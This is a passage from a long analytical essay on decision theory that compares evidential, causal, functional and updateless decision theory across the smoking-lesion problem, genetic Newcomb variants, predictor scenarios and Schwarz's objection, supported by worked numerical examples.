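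One response is to leave impossible acts out of the comparison, as *Functional Decision Theory* does when it states EDT formally. This has a strange consequence, which the paper credits to Wolfgang Spohn. Suppose an agent must choose between $1 and $100 and is certain that it will take the $1. Taking the $100 has probability zero, so the agent doesn't consider it and takes the $1, just as it was certain it would.

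*EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* describes the same problem for an agent that lives in a deterministic universe, knows its own source code and must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. If the agent is sure that it will take the $5, conditioning on taking the $10 gives "complete garbage", and it may always take the $5, depending on how it handles that result. In the smoking-gene problem, an agent certain that it will abstain would likewise abstain, and one certain that it will smoke would smoke, whatever the gene does.

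Trembles make the conditional probabilities well defined by giving every act a positive probability, but those conditional probabilities may be misleading. *Functional Decision Theory* illustrates this with the Cosmic Ray Problem, in which an agent again chooses between $1 and $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes the agent do the opposite of what it would have done, and it then has to pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. Suppose the agent believes that it almost always takes the $1. If it takes the $100, a ray has almost certainly struck it, and it ends up with $100 − $1,000 = −$900. EDT therefore recommends the $1, and an agent that follows this advice does almost always take the $1, so its belief is correct.

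Another pattern is also stable. If the agent believed that it almost always took the $100, then taking the $1 would be the sign of a cosmic ray, and EDT would recommend the $100. A tremble gives the act the agent avoids a positive probability, but the resulting figures describe only the occasions when the agent's choice went wrong.

### A population of deliberating agents

The following illustrative calculation does not come from the literature. Suppose 1,000 agents all enjoy smoking, follow EDT, and know both facts about themselves and each other. As before, 200 carry the gene, and the cancer risks and utilities are unchanged. The agents all have the same information, so they make the same decision and differ only in their trembles. A decision is stable here if it still has the higher expected utility once everyone has made it.

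Suppose that everyone decides to abstain, and that 1 per cent of carriers and 1 per cent of non-carriers smoke by accident. The smokers are then 2 carriers and 8 non-carriers.

P(gene | smoke) = 2 / 10 = 0.2

P(gene | abstain) = 198 / 990 = 0.2

P(cancer) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, whatever the agent does

EU_e(smoke) = 10 − 26 = −16

EU_e(abstain) = −26

Abstaining is not stable, because smoking is no evidence of the gene, and by EDT's own standard every agent would do better if it decided to smoke. If everyone decides to smoke instead, the scores are the same and smoking is stable. These are also the scores CDT gave in the first worked example.

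Now suppose everyone decides to abstain but carriers tremble four times as often, at 4 per cent. The smokers are then 8 carriers and 8 non-carriers.

P(gene | smoke) = 8 / 16 = 0.5

P(gene | abstain) = 192 / 984 ≈ 0.195

EU_e(smoke) = 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −40

EU_e(abstain) ≈ −0.256 × 100 ≈ −26

This time abstaining is stable. Smoking is as strong a sign of the gene as in the first table, because in both cases carriers smoke four times as often as non-carriers (80 per cent against 20 in the first table). Abstaining is much weaker evidence against having the gene than it was there, because nearly all the carriers now abstain too.

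Whether smoking is also stable depends on how the gene affects trembles in the other direction, when agents that have decided to smoke abstain by accident.

| Effect of the gene on trembles | Scores if all decide to abstain (smoke, abstain) | Scores if all decide to smoke (smoke, abstain) | Stable decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −16, −26 | −16, −26 | Smoke |
| Carriers tremble four times as often in both directions | −40, −25.6 | −15.6, −50 | Either |
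| Carriers tremble into smoking four times as often, and into abstaining a quarter as often | −40, −25.6 | −16.4, −14.7 | Abstain |

If the gene just makes people clumsy, EDT has two stable decisions, and the agents' expectations about themselves determine which one they make. Abstaining is the only stable decision if the gene pulls people towards cigarettes. Making the trembles rarer doesn't remove the effect. If 4 carriers in a million and 1 non-carrier in a million smoked by accident, the probability of the gene given smoking would still be 0.5. When trembles are rare, abstaining is stable whenever carriers smoke by accident more than about 1.9 times as often as non-carriers. EDT's recommendation therefore depends on the ratio of two tiny probabilities, and the original story doesn't specify either of them.

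The calculation also qualifies the claim in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) that EDT agents can smoke unless they lack introspection or consider themselves part of a class of agents with a similar decision procedure. Belonging to such a class makes smoking evidence of the gene only if the gene influences the procedure or its execution. In the first row of the table, all the agents use the same procedure and EDT still permits smoking.

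One could object, following Ahmed's answer to van Fraassen, that agents choose their decisions but not their accidents. The agents in the calculation should therefore consider only what deciding to smoke would reveal about the gene, not what smoking by accident would reveal. This removes the effect of a gene that acts only on execution. However, if everyone decides to abstain, the decision to smoke has probability zero and the original difficulty returns. A second kind of tremble, in the decision itself, is needed to make that probability positive, and the question is then whether the gene affects those trembles too.

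### Most people do not follow EDT

Defenders of the original problem can reply that the smokers in the data were meant to be ordinary people who smoke out of habit, craving or sociability, not EDT agents. If the deciding agent is the only EDT agent among them, its abstaining changes the data by at most one person, and the story is consistent.

The reply has some force, since an agent can't ignore data just because the people in it made their decisions in a different way. Perhaps nobody who jumped off a cliff used EDT to decide, but an EDT agent should still expect jumping to kill it.

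But the two cases differ because a fall from a cliff kills people whatever made them jump, whereas the correlation between smoking and the gene comes entirely from how people end up smoking. An agent that calculates expected utilities may end up smoking in a different way, and then the table is evidence about its genes only if the gene influences its calculation or how it carries out the result. *Functional Decision Theory* points out that the table can be accurate for an EDT agent only if the other people use a different procedure and the agent doesn't know that they do.

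An agent that picks its reference class in this way still seems to be following EDT, though a critic may object that relying on causal knowledge gives up what made EDT distinctive. EDT is a rule for choosing an act once the probabilities are given, and it does not limit the evidence an agent may use to arrive at them. Price's view that beliefs about causes should constrain conditional probabilities is a version of EDT, not a rejection of it. The critic is right, though, that EDT gives no rule for choosing the class, and that much of the work in solving this problem is choosing it.

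A real agent might not know whether it is typical. Suppose it gives probability w to its choice depending on the gene as other people's choices do, and otherwise believes that its choice is unrelated to the gene. Suppose also that its choice is no evidence about which of these is true. Smoking then raises its probability of cancer by 0.353 × w, so EDT forbids smoking if w is more than about 28 per cent. An agent that thinks it is probably an exception may therefore still have to abstain. The reply largely succeeds for people with ordinary doubts about their own reasoning, but it fails for the agent in most philosophical discussions, which knows exactly how it decides.

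Neal sees the same problem for his Newcomb predictor. A participant who thinks of a clever and unusual argument for taking both boxes may conclude that statistics about other people no longer apply to him. Neal proposes that the predictor keep its categories secret, or make them so narrow that the participant's oddities are common within his category. The smoking-gene problem has no equivalent remedy if the agent already knows that it follows EDT and the smokers in the data do not.

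### Stipulating the probabilities

Another reply is that a thought experiment can stipulate any probabilities. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023), a mathematical treatment of several decision problems, for example, takes a correlation between the desire to smoke and smoking to be implicit in the problem statement, and concludes that EDT prescribes refraining. On this view, it doesn't matter where the agent's probabilities come from, because a theory of choice should give good advice to any agent with coherent probabilities, even one that is wrong about the world.

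The stipulation is legitimate, but it proves less than the original counterexample was meant to prove. An agent that uses the first table and works out that it will abstain must put its cancer risk at 14.7 per cent. If it knows that all agents like itself abstain, and that a fifth of them carry the gene, it should put the risk at 26 per cent. It can keep the lower figure only if it ignores something it knows or has a special reason to think it lacks the gene. An agent with badly founded beliefs may choose badly under CDT as well as under EDT. The stipulated case shows that the two formulas can disagree, but not that EDT gives bad advice to an agent whose probabilities are accurate.

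The difficulty doesn't arise if the problem stipulates facts about this particular agent. In a variant from *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, an honest and all-knowing predictor tells the agent that either it has the lesion and will smoke, or it doesn't have the lesion and won't smoke. The agent needs no reference class because this information is about the agent itself. Smoking would prove that it has the lesion, and abstaining would prove that it doesn't. With the running example's numbers, smoking therefore scores 10 − 90 = −80 and abstaining scores −10, so EDT recommends abstaining.

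The consistency objection does not apply to this version, even if every agent follows EDT. Trembles aside, these agents abstain after hearing the announcement, so an honest predictor can make it only to those without the gene, and they are right to conclude that they lack it. Under CDT, they should still smoke, because smoking cannot give anyone the gene. But the correlation now comes from a predictor that knows both the agent's genes and what the agent will decide, rather than from the gene's influence on smoking.

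## Is a predictor that reads genes the same as one that models reasoning?

A predictor could have information about the agent's genes but none about its reasoning. Caspar Oesterheld proposed such a case in 2015, and *Did EDT get it right all along?*, a later essay, discusses it as the "Two-Boxing Gene". In this genetic Newcomb problem, a study has found that most people who take both boxes carry a certain gene and that people who take one box lack it. The predictor looks only at the agent's DNA and puts $1 million in the opaque box if the gene is absent. The transparent box holds $1,000 as usual, and the agent doesn't know whether it has the gene.

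Oesterheld guessed that most of his readers would take one box. He then asked how the case differs from the smoking-gene problem, where the usual advice is to smoke.

### One graph for three problems

In the genetic version, as in the smoking-gene problem and Newcomb's problem, the act and the outcome have a common cause.

| | Earlier state | Act | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking-gene problem | Gene | Smoke or abstain | Cancer or no cancer |
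| Genetic Newcomb problem | Gene | Take both boxes or one | Opaque box empty or full |
| Newcomb's problem | State of the agent's brain before the forecast | Take both boxes or one | Opaque box empty or full |

The predictor adds a node to the graph between the earlier state and the box, but in the genetic case it only uses the gene to determine whether the box contains money. Removing that node and drawing an arrow straight from the gene to the box gives the smoking graph with new labels.

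The figures of the running example carry over too, with taking both boxes in place of smoking. Suppose that the DNA test misreads one person in ten, so the opaque box is empty for 90 per cent of carriers and 10 per cent of non-carriers. Let the small sum be worth 10 and the large one 100. Then:

EU_e(both boxes) = 10 + 0.5 × 100 = 60

EU_e(one box) ≈ 0.853 × 100 = 85.3

EU_c(both boxes) = 10 + 0.74 × 100 = 84

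EU_c(one box) = 0.74 × 100 = 74

Each score is 100 higher than its counterpart in the smoking case, because a full box is a gain of the same size as the loss from cancer. EDT recommends taking one box in this case and not smoking in the other, while CDT recommends taking both boxes and smoking.

### The argument for a single answer

If the two cases have the same probabilities, utilities and graph, it is hard to see what could justify different advice. This is a problem for people who want to smoke and also take one box, but it doesn't favour either EDT or CDT, since each theory's formula already treats the cases alike.

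*Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* uses the argument in favour of EDT. In its A,B-Game, people with one gene live to 100 and people with another die of cancer at about 40. A predictor that is never wrong announces that everyone who presses button A has the good gene and everyone who presses button B has the bad one. The essay recommends pressing A, and even paying a lot to do so. It answers the objection that nobody can choose their genes by saying that nobody can change the contents of Newcomb's box either, and that one-boxers already accept this. If the predictor were right only 90 per cent of the time, the amount worth paying would shrink but not drop to zero.

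The same essay describes a case that limits the argument. Suppose 90 per cent of people with the good gene press A without thinking, and 10 per cent of people with the bad gene press A because they have reasoned as the essay recommends. If the two genes are equally common, nine out of ten people who press A have the good gene, but everyone who presses A because of that reasoning has the bad gene. The essay reasonably treats this as a different game, but the graph and the overall statistics alone are not enough to tell the two games apart.

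The reference-class problem is therefore a reason, even under EDT, to distinguish a gene from a model of the agent. A good model forecasts the act even when the agent reasons in an unusual way, but a gene identified in a study of other people may lose its predictive value for someone who has read the study. *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* proposes to judge a study by how accurately it describes its subjects and how well those subjects represent later agents who know its results. If the study does well on both, EDT treats the gene like any other predictor.

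### Which link can one cut?

Another argument for the mixed answer depends on how one imagines acting differently. To ask what would happen if a carrier abstained, one has to imagine the causal chain breaking somewhere between the hidden cause and the act. Suppose the cause is a lesion that lies outside the reasoning part of the brain and affects the agent by releasing hormones. One can imagine the hormones failing to arrive. This contradicts the stipulation that the lesion makes people smoke, but it is physically coherent, and the lesion still causes cancer. Most people would say it is still the same problem.

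In Newcomb's problem, the corresponding break would be between the agent's brain and its decision. It is hard to picture a brain that settles on one box while its owner decides on two, unless something like a chip overrides the brain. One could instead break the link between the brain and the forecast, but then the predictor would no longer be predicting what the agent does. So when people imagine the agent deciding differently, they also imagine a different forecast.

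By this standard, the genetic Newcomb problem belongs with the smoking problem if the gene works through something like a hormone, because the gene could then fail to influence the agent and still show up in the DNA test. But if the gene shapes how the agent reasons, there is no hormone between them, and cutting the link is nearly as hard to imagine as in Newcomb's problem.

The argument works better as an explanation of people's intuitions than as advice. It depends partly on convention, since people decide which changes leave a story recognisably the same. An agent that wants the million has no obvious reason to care about such conventions.

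### Acting through a decision procedure

Timeless, updateless and functional decision theory distinguish the two predictors by whether their predictions depend on the agent's reasoning. Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) adds a node to the causal graph for the output of the agent's decision procedure, treated as an abstract computation, and intervenes on that node. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) has the agent choose a whole policy, meaning an action for each possible observation, without first updating its beliefs on what it has observed.

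Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out FDT in *Functional Decision Theory*, and Soares and Levinstein presented it in a journal in 2020. The theory relies on a relation called subjunctive dependence. Two systems that compute the same function both subjunctively depend on it. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case. A scribe who copies down the first calculator's result, for example, also depends on the sum. But if both calculators happen to be pink, their colours are merely correlated, because the second would still be pink if the first were green.

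For FDT, a good forecast of the agent is like the other calculator's result, and a gene is like its colour. Fixing the output of the agent's procedure therefore changes the forecast but not the gene, and the expected utility of an act is:

EU_f(A) = Σ P(O | do(output = A)) × U(A and O)

In the smoking case the probability of cancer stays at 0.26, so the scores are the same as under CDT. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem models the agent and is right nine times in ten, and that the small sum is worth 10 and the large one 100. The opaque box is then full with probability 0.9 if the procedure outputs one box and 0.1 if it outputs both.

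| | Score with the sure gain of 10 | Score without it | FDT's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking-gene problem | −16 | −26 | Smoke |
| Newcomb's problem | 10 + 10 = 20 | 90 | One box |
| Genetic Newcomb problem, if the gene doesn't depend on the procedure | 84 | 74 | Both boxes |

*Functional Decision Theory* supports the distinction with a test that even a CDT agent can apply. If the agent is offered a binding promise to take one box before the predictor makes its forecast, it accepts, because the promise causes the predictor to fill the box. If it is offered a binding promise never to smoke before any cancer spreads, it refuses, because it would give up the pleasure without changing its health. By the same test, the genetic case is like smoking, because a promise to take one box doesn't alter anyone's DNA, even if the agent makes it years before the predictor takes a sample.

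The appeal of one-boxing may not depend on whether the predictor models the agent's reasoning. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* objects that FDT agents fail to take one box in most instances of Newcomb's problem, though support for one-boxing is one of the theory's main motivations. Suppose a predictor goes by nationality, because people from some countries usually take both boxes. An agent's reasoning doesn't affect its nationality, so an FDT agent takes both boxes, however accurate the predictor has been. Defenders of FDT accept this result and think it correct. Their position is consistent, but it gives up the simple argument that one should take one box because one-boxers leave rich, since one-boxers may leave just as rich when the predictor goes by nationality.

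### A device that may predict or compel

In a story called Alien Implant, the agent can't tell which kind of case it faces. Everyone has a small black box in their brain with a dial that never moves. People with the dial in the first position smoke and die of cancer, and people with it in the second position do neither. Some scientists think the box reads the brain and predicts its owner's choice, while others think it writes to the brain and causes that choice.

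Defenders of the story argue that it doesn't matter whether the box compels or forecasts, because smokers die and abstainers live either way. A critic replied that if the box compels people and a tenth of them have the unlucky setting, that tenth would die even if everyone were persuaded to stop smoking. If the box forecasts, persuading everyone would save them all. Defenders answer that nobody could persuade a person whose box compels them to smoke, so anyone who is persuaded must already have the lucky setting.

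The critic supposes that something outside the story overrides the box, as an intervention does, while the defenders keep the story intact and ask what a person should infer from their own choice. The disagreement between CDT and EDT reappears whenever the box compels the choice, and nothing in the story settles it neutrally.

An agent that is unsure which kind of box it faces can at least use FDT to decide what to do. Suppose the agent assigns probability r to the box being a forecaster, and that smoking is worth 10 and cancer is worth −100, as before. If the box compels, the agent's risk of cancer is some fixed p whatever its procedure outputs. If the box forecasts, the risk is 1 for smoking and 0 for abstaining.

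EU_f(smoke) = 10 − 100 × (r + (1 − r) × p)

EU_f(abstain) = −100 × (1 − r) × p

The difference is 10 − 100 × r, which does not depend on p, so the agent should abstain if it thinks the chance that the box forecasts is above 10 per cent.

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* also objects that FDT's advice changes abruptly between cases that hardly differ. In this calculation, the advice switches as r rises past 0.1, but the two scores approach each other smoothly and are equal at the switch. CDT behaves the same way when the agent is unsure whether smoking causes cancer. The objection is stronger when the agent knows exactly how the predictor works and its method lies between reading a gene and running a simulation. FDT must then determine whether the forecast depends on the agent's procedure, and a slight change to the predictor's method might reverse the answer.

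### How the predictor found the gene

The answer in the genetic Newcomb problem also depends on how the predictor came to look at this gene, which Oesterheld's story leaves out. *Did EDT get it right all along?* reports an argument for this that Dai made in a comment. Suppose the predictor runs a study to find out which genes go with which decision procedures. If followers of UDT take one box, the study will associate their genes with taking one box. The DNA test then works as a crude simulation of UDT, so an agent that follows UDT should take one box.

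Suppose, for example, that 200 of 1,000 earlier players carry a harmless gene, and that 150 of these carriers follow UDT. Nobody without the gene follows UDT. The players who don't follow UDT split evenly between taking one box and taking both. The predictor compares how often carriers and non-carriers take both boxes, and from then on leaves the opaque box empty for the group that does so more often.

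- If UDT outputs "both boxes", 175 of the 200 carriers take both, or 87.5 per cent, against 50 per cent of non-carriers. Later carriers find the opaque box empty, and a follower of UDT gets $1,000.
- If UDT outputs "one box", only 25 carriers take both, or 12.5 per cent. Later non-carriers find the box empty, and a follower of UDT gets $1 million.

What the predictor infers from the gene depends on UDT's output, so it differs between the two cases even though everyone's genes are the same.

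Dai contrasted this with a predictor that picks a gene at random from a list of all human genes and happens to pick one that correlates with taking both boxes. UDT's output doesn't affect which gene is picked, so the same number of people find the million whether UDT takes one box or two, and its followers may as well take both and get the extra $1,000. Dai thought this was the right analogue of the medical cases, because nothing in them searches for a gene that correlates with smoking and then gives its carriers cancer. Oesterheld was not immediately persuaded. He thought a gene plays the same role in the graph whether a cell turns it into a disease or a predictor turns it into money.

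Oddly, Dai's distinction implies that UDT might recommend taking one box with one predictor and both boxes with another that uses an identical DNA test, because of how each predictor selected its gene years earlier. But a follower of EDT also needs some of that history to choose a reference class.

### The coin-flip creation problem

*Did EDT get it right all along?* proposes a case meant to remove this ambiguity. A perfectly trustworthy predictor tells you that it created you and that it tossed a coin on the day you were born. If the coin came up heads, it built you to take one box in this problem and put $1 million in the opaque box. If the coin came up tails, it built you to take both boxes and left the opaque box empty. You don't know how it ensured your decision. It may have given you a particular decision theory, or added one fixed rule to an ordinary human brain.

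Taking one box proves that the coin came up heads. EDT therefore scores it at $1 million and taking both at $1,000. The coin is not a copy of anyone's reasoning, so CDT and TDT hold its probability at one half:

EU_c(one box) = 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000

EU_c(both boxes) = $500,000 + $1,000 = $501,000

The essay argues that EDT is right in this case, and therefore also in the smoking-gene problem, because the two have the same structure. It rejects the objection that a person made in this way has no choice. It argues that physics determines everyone's decisions, and people still have to deliberate because they don't know in advance what they will decide.

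One reader objected with a story about three gurus, who teach CDT, EDT and a theory like FDT respectively. Each guru receives two of the predictor's children, one from a heads toss and one from a tails toss. EDT's guru teaches both of his pupils to take one box. The heads child does so and gets the million. The tails child intends to take one box, finds that it has taken both, and gets $1,000. The other gurus' pupils get the same payoffs, because the coin toss determined what each child would do. The essay's reply, in the discussion below it, is that the predictor needn't thwart a child's intentions. It could have made the tails child someone who hears the case for EDT and finds it unconvincing.

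That reply keeps the story consistent, but it doesn't save the claim that EDT wins. If the predictor creates 1,000 people with a fair coin, about 500 get the million, whatever theory anyone teaches or believes. Taking one box is only evidence of being among those 500. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, if a good argument convinced all 1,000 people to take one box, the predictor would have reason to fill all 1,000 boxes. The essay grants something close to this. It supposes that the coin produces equal numbers of heads and tails worlds, each with a copy of the agent, and concludes that an agent that cared equally about all its copies would be indifferent between the acts.

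In the essay's next version, the predictor creates you as before, but then simulates your decision and fills the box according to the simulation instead of the coin. UDT would probably take one box here. The essay calls this puzzling because the correlation between the choice and the money is exactly the same as before.

The two versions give different results if the predictor sometimes fails to build people as intended. Suppose it fails one time in ten, and the person then does the opposite. Of 1,000 people, the coin lands heads for 500 and tails for 500. In the original version, 450 of the heads people take one box and get the million, while 50 of the tails people take one box and get nothing. In the simulation version, all 500 people who take one box get the million, including those 50. This is because the money depends on the coin in the original version and on the decision in the simulation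 version. That difference remains when the predictor never fails, although the results are then the same.

### Schwarz's objection

In all these cases, FDT requires the agent to suppose that its own procedure outputs something other than what it actually outputs. But a procedure that outputs "smoke" for a given input does so by logical necessity, just as 6288 + 1048 is 7336, so there is no possible world in which it outputs "abstain" for that input. Schwarz complains in *On Functional Decision Theory* that Yudkowsky and Soares never explain how to work out probabilities under such a supposition.

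He gives three reasons for thinking this is more than a missing detail. In mathematics, people reason from impossible suppositions, usually to show that they are impossible. Supposing that there is a largest prime, for example, leads to a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. By this kind of reasoning, if FDT in fact takes one box, then supposing that it takes both implies that the opaque box is empty and also that it is full.

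The supposition also seems to leave the agent with degrees of belief that aren't probabilities in the ordinary sense. The agent must stay certain of elementary arithmetic to calculate anything. But arithmetic entails what the procedure really outputs, so the agent would be certain of some facts while denying what follows from them. Schwarz therefore doubts the paper's claim that FDT can use James Joyce's mathematical foundation.

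Finally, the supposition is about a function, not a single event. An agent that supposes that FDT abstains in the smoking-gene problem may therefore also have to suppose that FDT acts differently in similar problems elsewhere. If so, FDT may recommend an act here because of the benefits of a different act in some other situation.

Schwarz uses a case called Procreation to show how far the supposition reaches. An agent knows that having children would make its life miserable, but it still values existing. It has reason to believe that its father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the agent probably would not exist, so FDT recommends having them. Nozick's Joe also thinks about his father, and what he may have passed on, when deciding whether to become an athlete. According to FDT, Joe should ignore his father, who influenced him only through genes,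 but Schwarz's agent should take its father into account because he used the same decision procedure. Schwarz thinks that both agents are equally unable to affect their fathers' pasts.

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares admit that their theory's main drawback compared with CDT is the lack of a satisfactory account of reasoning from logically impossible premises, but they call the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. An FDT agent also needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would change if the output of the agent's decision procedure changed. People seem able to do this when they notice that someone is predicting them.

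The analogy helps while the agent is still deliberating, because it doesn't yet know its output, just as mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is true. It is less helpful to an agent that can work out its output in advance. The analogy also doesn't establish which facts should change along with the output, which is the central question in the dispute about genes. To get around this problem, the paper considers having the agent ask what would happen if it used a different procedure. But the predictor has modelled the actual procedure, so the agent would also have to imagine the predictor treating that procedure as if it behaved like the other one, which raises the original difficulty again. Later writers have tried to solve the problem with mathematical models of the predictor and with a variant called pragmatic FDT.

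Schwarz suggests a simpler supposition: "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". This could be true, since agents of either kind are possible, but it leaves the smoking-gene problem as open as an impossible supposition would. Someone still has to decide whether the supposition should change the probability of the gene. In the first worked example, half of all smokers carry the gene. If supposing that one is the kind of agent who smokes means conditioning on it, the probability of the gene rises to 0.5 and the agent should abstain. If it means changing the agent's disposition while holding its genes fixed, the probability stays at 0.2 and the agent should smoke.

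### Perfect correlation

The problem is most acute when the gene and smoking are perfectly correlated. Suppose that all 200 carriers in the running example smoke and none of the 800 non-carriers do. EDT then gives the same scores as after the all-knowing predictor's announcement, −80 for smoking and −10 for abstaining. CDT still gives −16 for smoking and −26 for abstaining if the agent puts the probability of the gene at 0.2, but calculating those scores requires considering a carrier who abstains and a non-carrier who smokes, and the example contains neither.

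Some people respond that advice is pointless here, because a person with the gene will smoke whatever anyone tells them. This is right if the gene overrides the agent's decision. But it is hard to say how strong the correlation must be before advice becomes useless. People are still free to deliberate when the correlation is 51 per cent or 98 per cent, and nothing obvious happens between 98 and 100 per cent to stop their decision from being a choice.

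Suppose a variable in a program's code has always matched the program's choices in Newcomb's problem, and the predictor reads only this variable. If the variable plays no part in the program's reasoning, a program that could inspect it could take both boxes whatever the variable's value, and the match would fail. The match can be guaranteed for every such program only if the variable controls the reasoning or overrides its result. A variable or gene that controls the reasoning so closely is effectively part of the decision procedure, and a predictor that reads it is no longer obviously different from one that models the agent.

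FDT and its relatives have no agreed answer in this limit. All followers of FDT facing the same problem make the same choice, so with a perfect correlation they all carry the gene or all lack it. If they all smoke, an agent that knows this also knows that it has the gene. If it holds its genes fixed, it scores −80 for smoking and −90 for abstaining. But if the correlation still holds when we suppose that FDT abstains, then all followers of FDT lack the gene in that case, and abstaining scores −10, which is far better than smoking.

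Readers of *Did EDT get it right all along?* divided in the same way over the coin-flip case. One argued that FDT takes both boxes, because the decision did not make the coin land tails. Another argued that UDT takes one box if the agent cares only about itself, because it can prove from the story that taking one box implies finding the million. A third thought that the agent's choice determines which world it is in, so if it takes one box, the predictor must have put some other agent in the tails world.

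On this last view, the choice doesn't change how many people smoke or get cancer. In the running example, 200 people smoke and 260 get cancer whether FDT recommends smoking or abstaining, and the recommendation affects only whether FDT's followers are among the carriers. An agent that cared equally about everyone would therefore be indifferent, while one that cared only about itself would abstain, provided it could make sense of the idea that it might have been born with different genes.

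## What stands in the way of a formal version in which the predictor models the agent?

The simplest predictor version of the smoking-gene problem reverses the order of events. Before an agent is born, a predictor examines the plan for it and forecasts whether it will smoke. If the predictor forecasts smoking, it puts a gene for cancer into the agent's DNA. Smoking is not caused by the gene and does not cause cancer, so smoking and cancer are correlated only because the predictor forecasts well.

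This is Newcomb's problem with a disease in place of an empty box. Suppose the predictor is right about nine smokers in ten and nine abstainers in ten, and that the gene raises the risk of cancer from 0.1 to 0.9, as in the running example. Then:

P(cancer | smoke) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

P(cancer | abstain) = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

EU_e(smoke) = 10 − 82 = −72

EU_e(abstain) = −18

FDT treats the forecast as another output of the agent's own procedure, so it gives the same scores and also recommends abstaining. CDT recommends smoking because the agent's DNA is already fixed.

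This version is easy to state because it leaves out half of the original story, in which the gene makes people smoke. It is difficult to put that half back and to specify what the predictor's model consists of. *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares developed FDT, quotes a correspondent who suggested that specification is the whole problem. The correspondent thought that people "are unable to correctly formalize problems in which there are high-performance predictors", not that their decision theories are wrong. On this view, once someone has fully specified such a problem, game theorists should get the right answer by standard methods. The suggestion is attractive, but a full specification has to settle several questions that the stories leave open.

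### A gene that follows the forecast and also causes smoking

Suppose the predictor implants the gene whenever it forecasts "smoke", and the gene also affects smoking at the rates in the running example, so that 80 per cent of carriers and 20 per cent of everyone else smoke. The predictor then changes the agent it is forecasting. An agent forecast to smoke gets the gene and smokes with probability 0.8, while an agent forecast to abstain does not get it and abstains with probability 0.8.

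Both forecasts have the same chance of coming true, so the predictor's accuracy doesn't determine which one it makes. It could give the gene to all 1,000 people, to nobody, or to an arbitrary subset, and in each case it would predict 800 of them correctly. The number of people who get cancer would range from 100 if nobody carries the gene to 900 if everyone does. An agent that knows only that the predictor is right four times in five therefore can't work out its own risk.

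The description also doesn't specify whether the forecast depends on the agent's reasoning. A predictor that uses only people's initials doesn't model anyone, yet its record is as good as that of a predictor that studies everyone closely. Applying FDT requires knowing which kind of predictor the agent faces.

One way to avoid the loop is to leave the gene unchanged and have the predictor impose a separate penalty. The gene influences the choice, and the predictor forecasts the choice and takes 100 units from anyone it classes as a smoker. This keeps both the gene and the predictor's model of the agent, and the remaining difficulties concern how to describe that model.

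### Which variable does the forecast depend on?

A predictor that "forecasts the choice" might forecast the agent's act or its decision. The two differ when the agent trembles. Suppose everyone decides to smoke, but one agent in twenty slips and abstains. A predictor that foresees decisions but not slips classes everyone as a smoker, including those who abstain by accident. An agent that knows its own decision therefore gets no better classification by abstaining, and EDT scores smoking 10 units higher. If the predictor foresees slips too, abstaining is proof of having been classed as an abstainer, and EDT scores abstaining at 0 and smoking at −90. The first predictor is right 95 per cent of the time, which would be excellent in most versions of the story, so a high success rate doesn't determine which act EDT favours.

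The forecast could also depend on the kind of agent rather than on what the agent would choose. For example, a predictor might class every follower of FDT as an abstainer because such agents have abstained in the past. If it only looks up which theory the agent follows, a follower of FDT can smoke without changing the forecast. If it instead works out what the theory recommends in this problem, the agent should abstain.

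Subjunctive dependence requires the predictor's model to compute the same function as the agent, so a formal version needs a way to determine whether it does. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* illustrates the difficulty with a foreign calculator that displays a minus sign exactly where an ordinary one would not. It argues that whether the two calculators compute the same function depends only on what the sign means to the people who use it.

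A variant called pragmatic FDT tries to avoid this problem. It counts two functions f and g as equivalent if a reversible relabelling φ of inputs and outputs turns one into the other:

g = φ ∘ f ∘ φ⁻¹

For the two calculators, φ leaves the inputs alone and reverses the sign of the outputs, so nobody needs to know what the sign means. The relabelling may cover only the inputs and outputs that matter to the decision. An agent that follows pragmatic FDT goes through four steps:

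1. It works out which act CDT recommends and takes that act's expected utility as a baseline.
2. It looks for processes in the world that are probably equivalent to its own decision-making, by comparing code or by testing many inputs.
3. For each candidate, it finds the best choice on the assumption that the other process chooses in the same way. It weights the result by the probability that the equivalence is real, and otherwise assumes that the world behaves as CDT expects.
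4. It adopts the best choice that beats the baseline, or follows CDT if none does.

In the original smoking-gene problem, the search finds no equivalence between the agent's decision and its gene, because the agent has no evidence that genes vary with decisions. The agent therefore smokes. In the genetic Newcomb problem, it takes both boxes for the same reason, even if the gene predicts two-boxing 99.9 per cent of the time. If the predictor simulates the agent, the equivalence is obvious and the agent abstains from smoking.

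However, the four steps can give the wrong answer, depending on how the agent scores the baseline. Suppose the agent is certain that the predictor runs an exact copy of it, so abstaining scores 0. The baseline is CDT's score for smoking, 10 − 100q, where q is the agent's prior probability of being classed as a smoker. If q is below 0.1, the baseline is positive and abstaining doesn't beat it. An agent that follows the four steps literally then smokes and ends up with −90. To get the intended answer, the agent must also take the copy into account when it scores the baseline.

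Pragmatic FDT is also meant to avoid Schwarz's objection about logically impossible suppositions. It limits how far the agent may follow the consequences of a choice it won't make. The limit seems sensible for a working program, but it doesn't explain what such a supposition means.

The search for equivalences also suggests a randomised trial to find out whether a predictor models reasoning or relies on something like a gene. Experimenters would have to randomly assign people to learn different arguments or decision rules before the forecast, and then see whether the forecasts differ. Randomising the act itself would not work, because if experimenters tossed a coin after the forecast and ordered people to smoke or abstain accordingly, even a superb model of human reasoning would be right only half the time.

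### Does the gene change the procedure or only its inputs?

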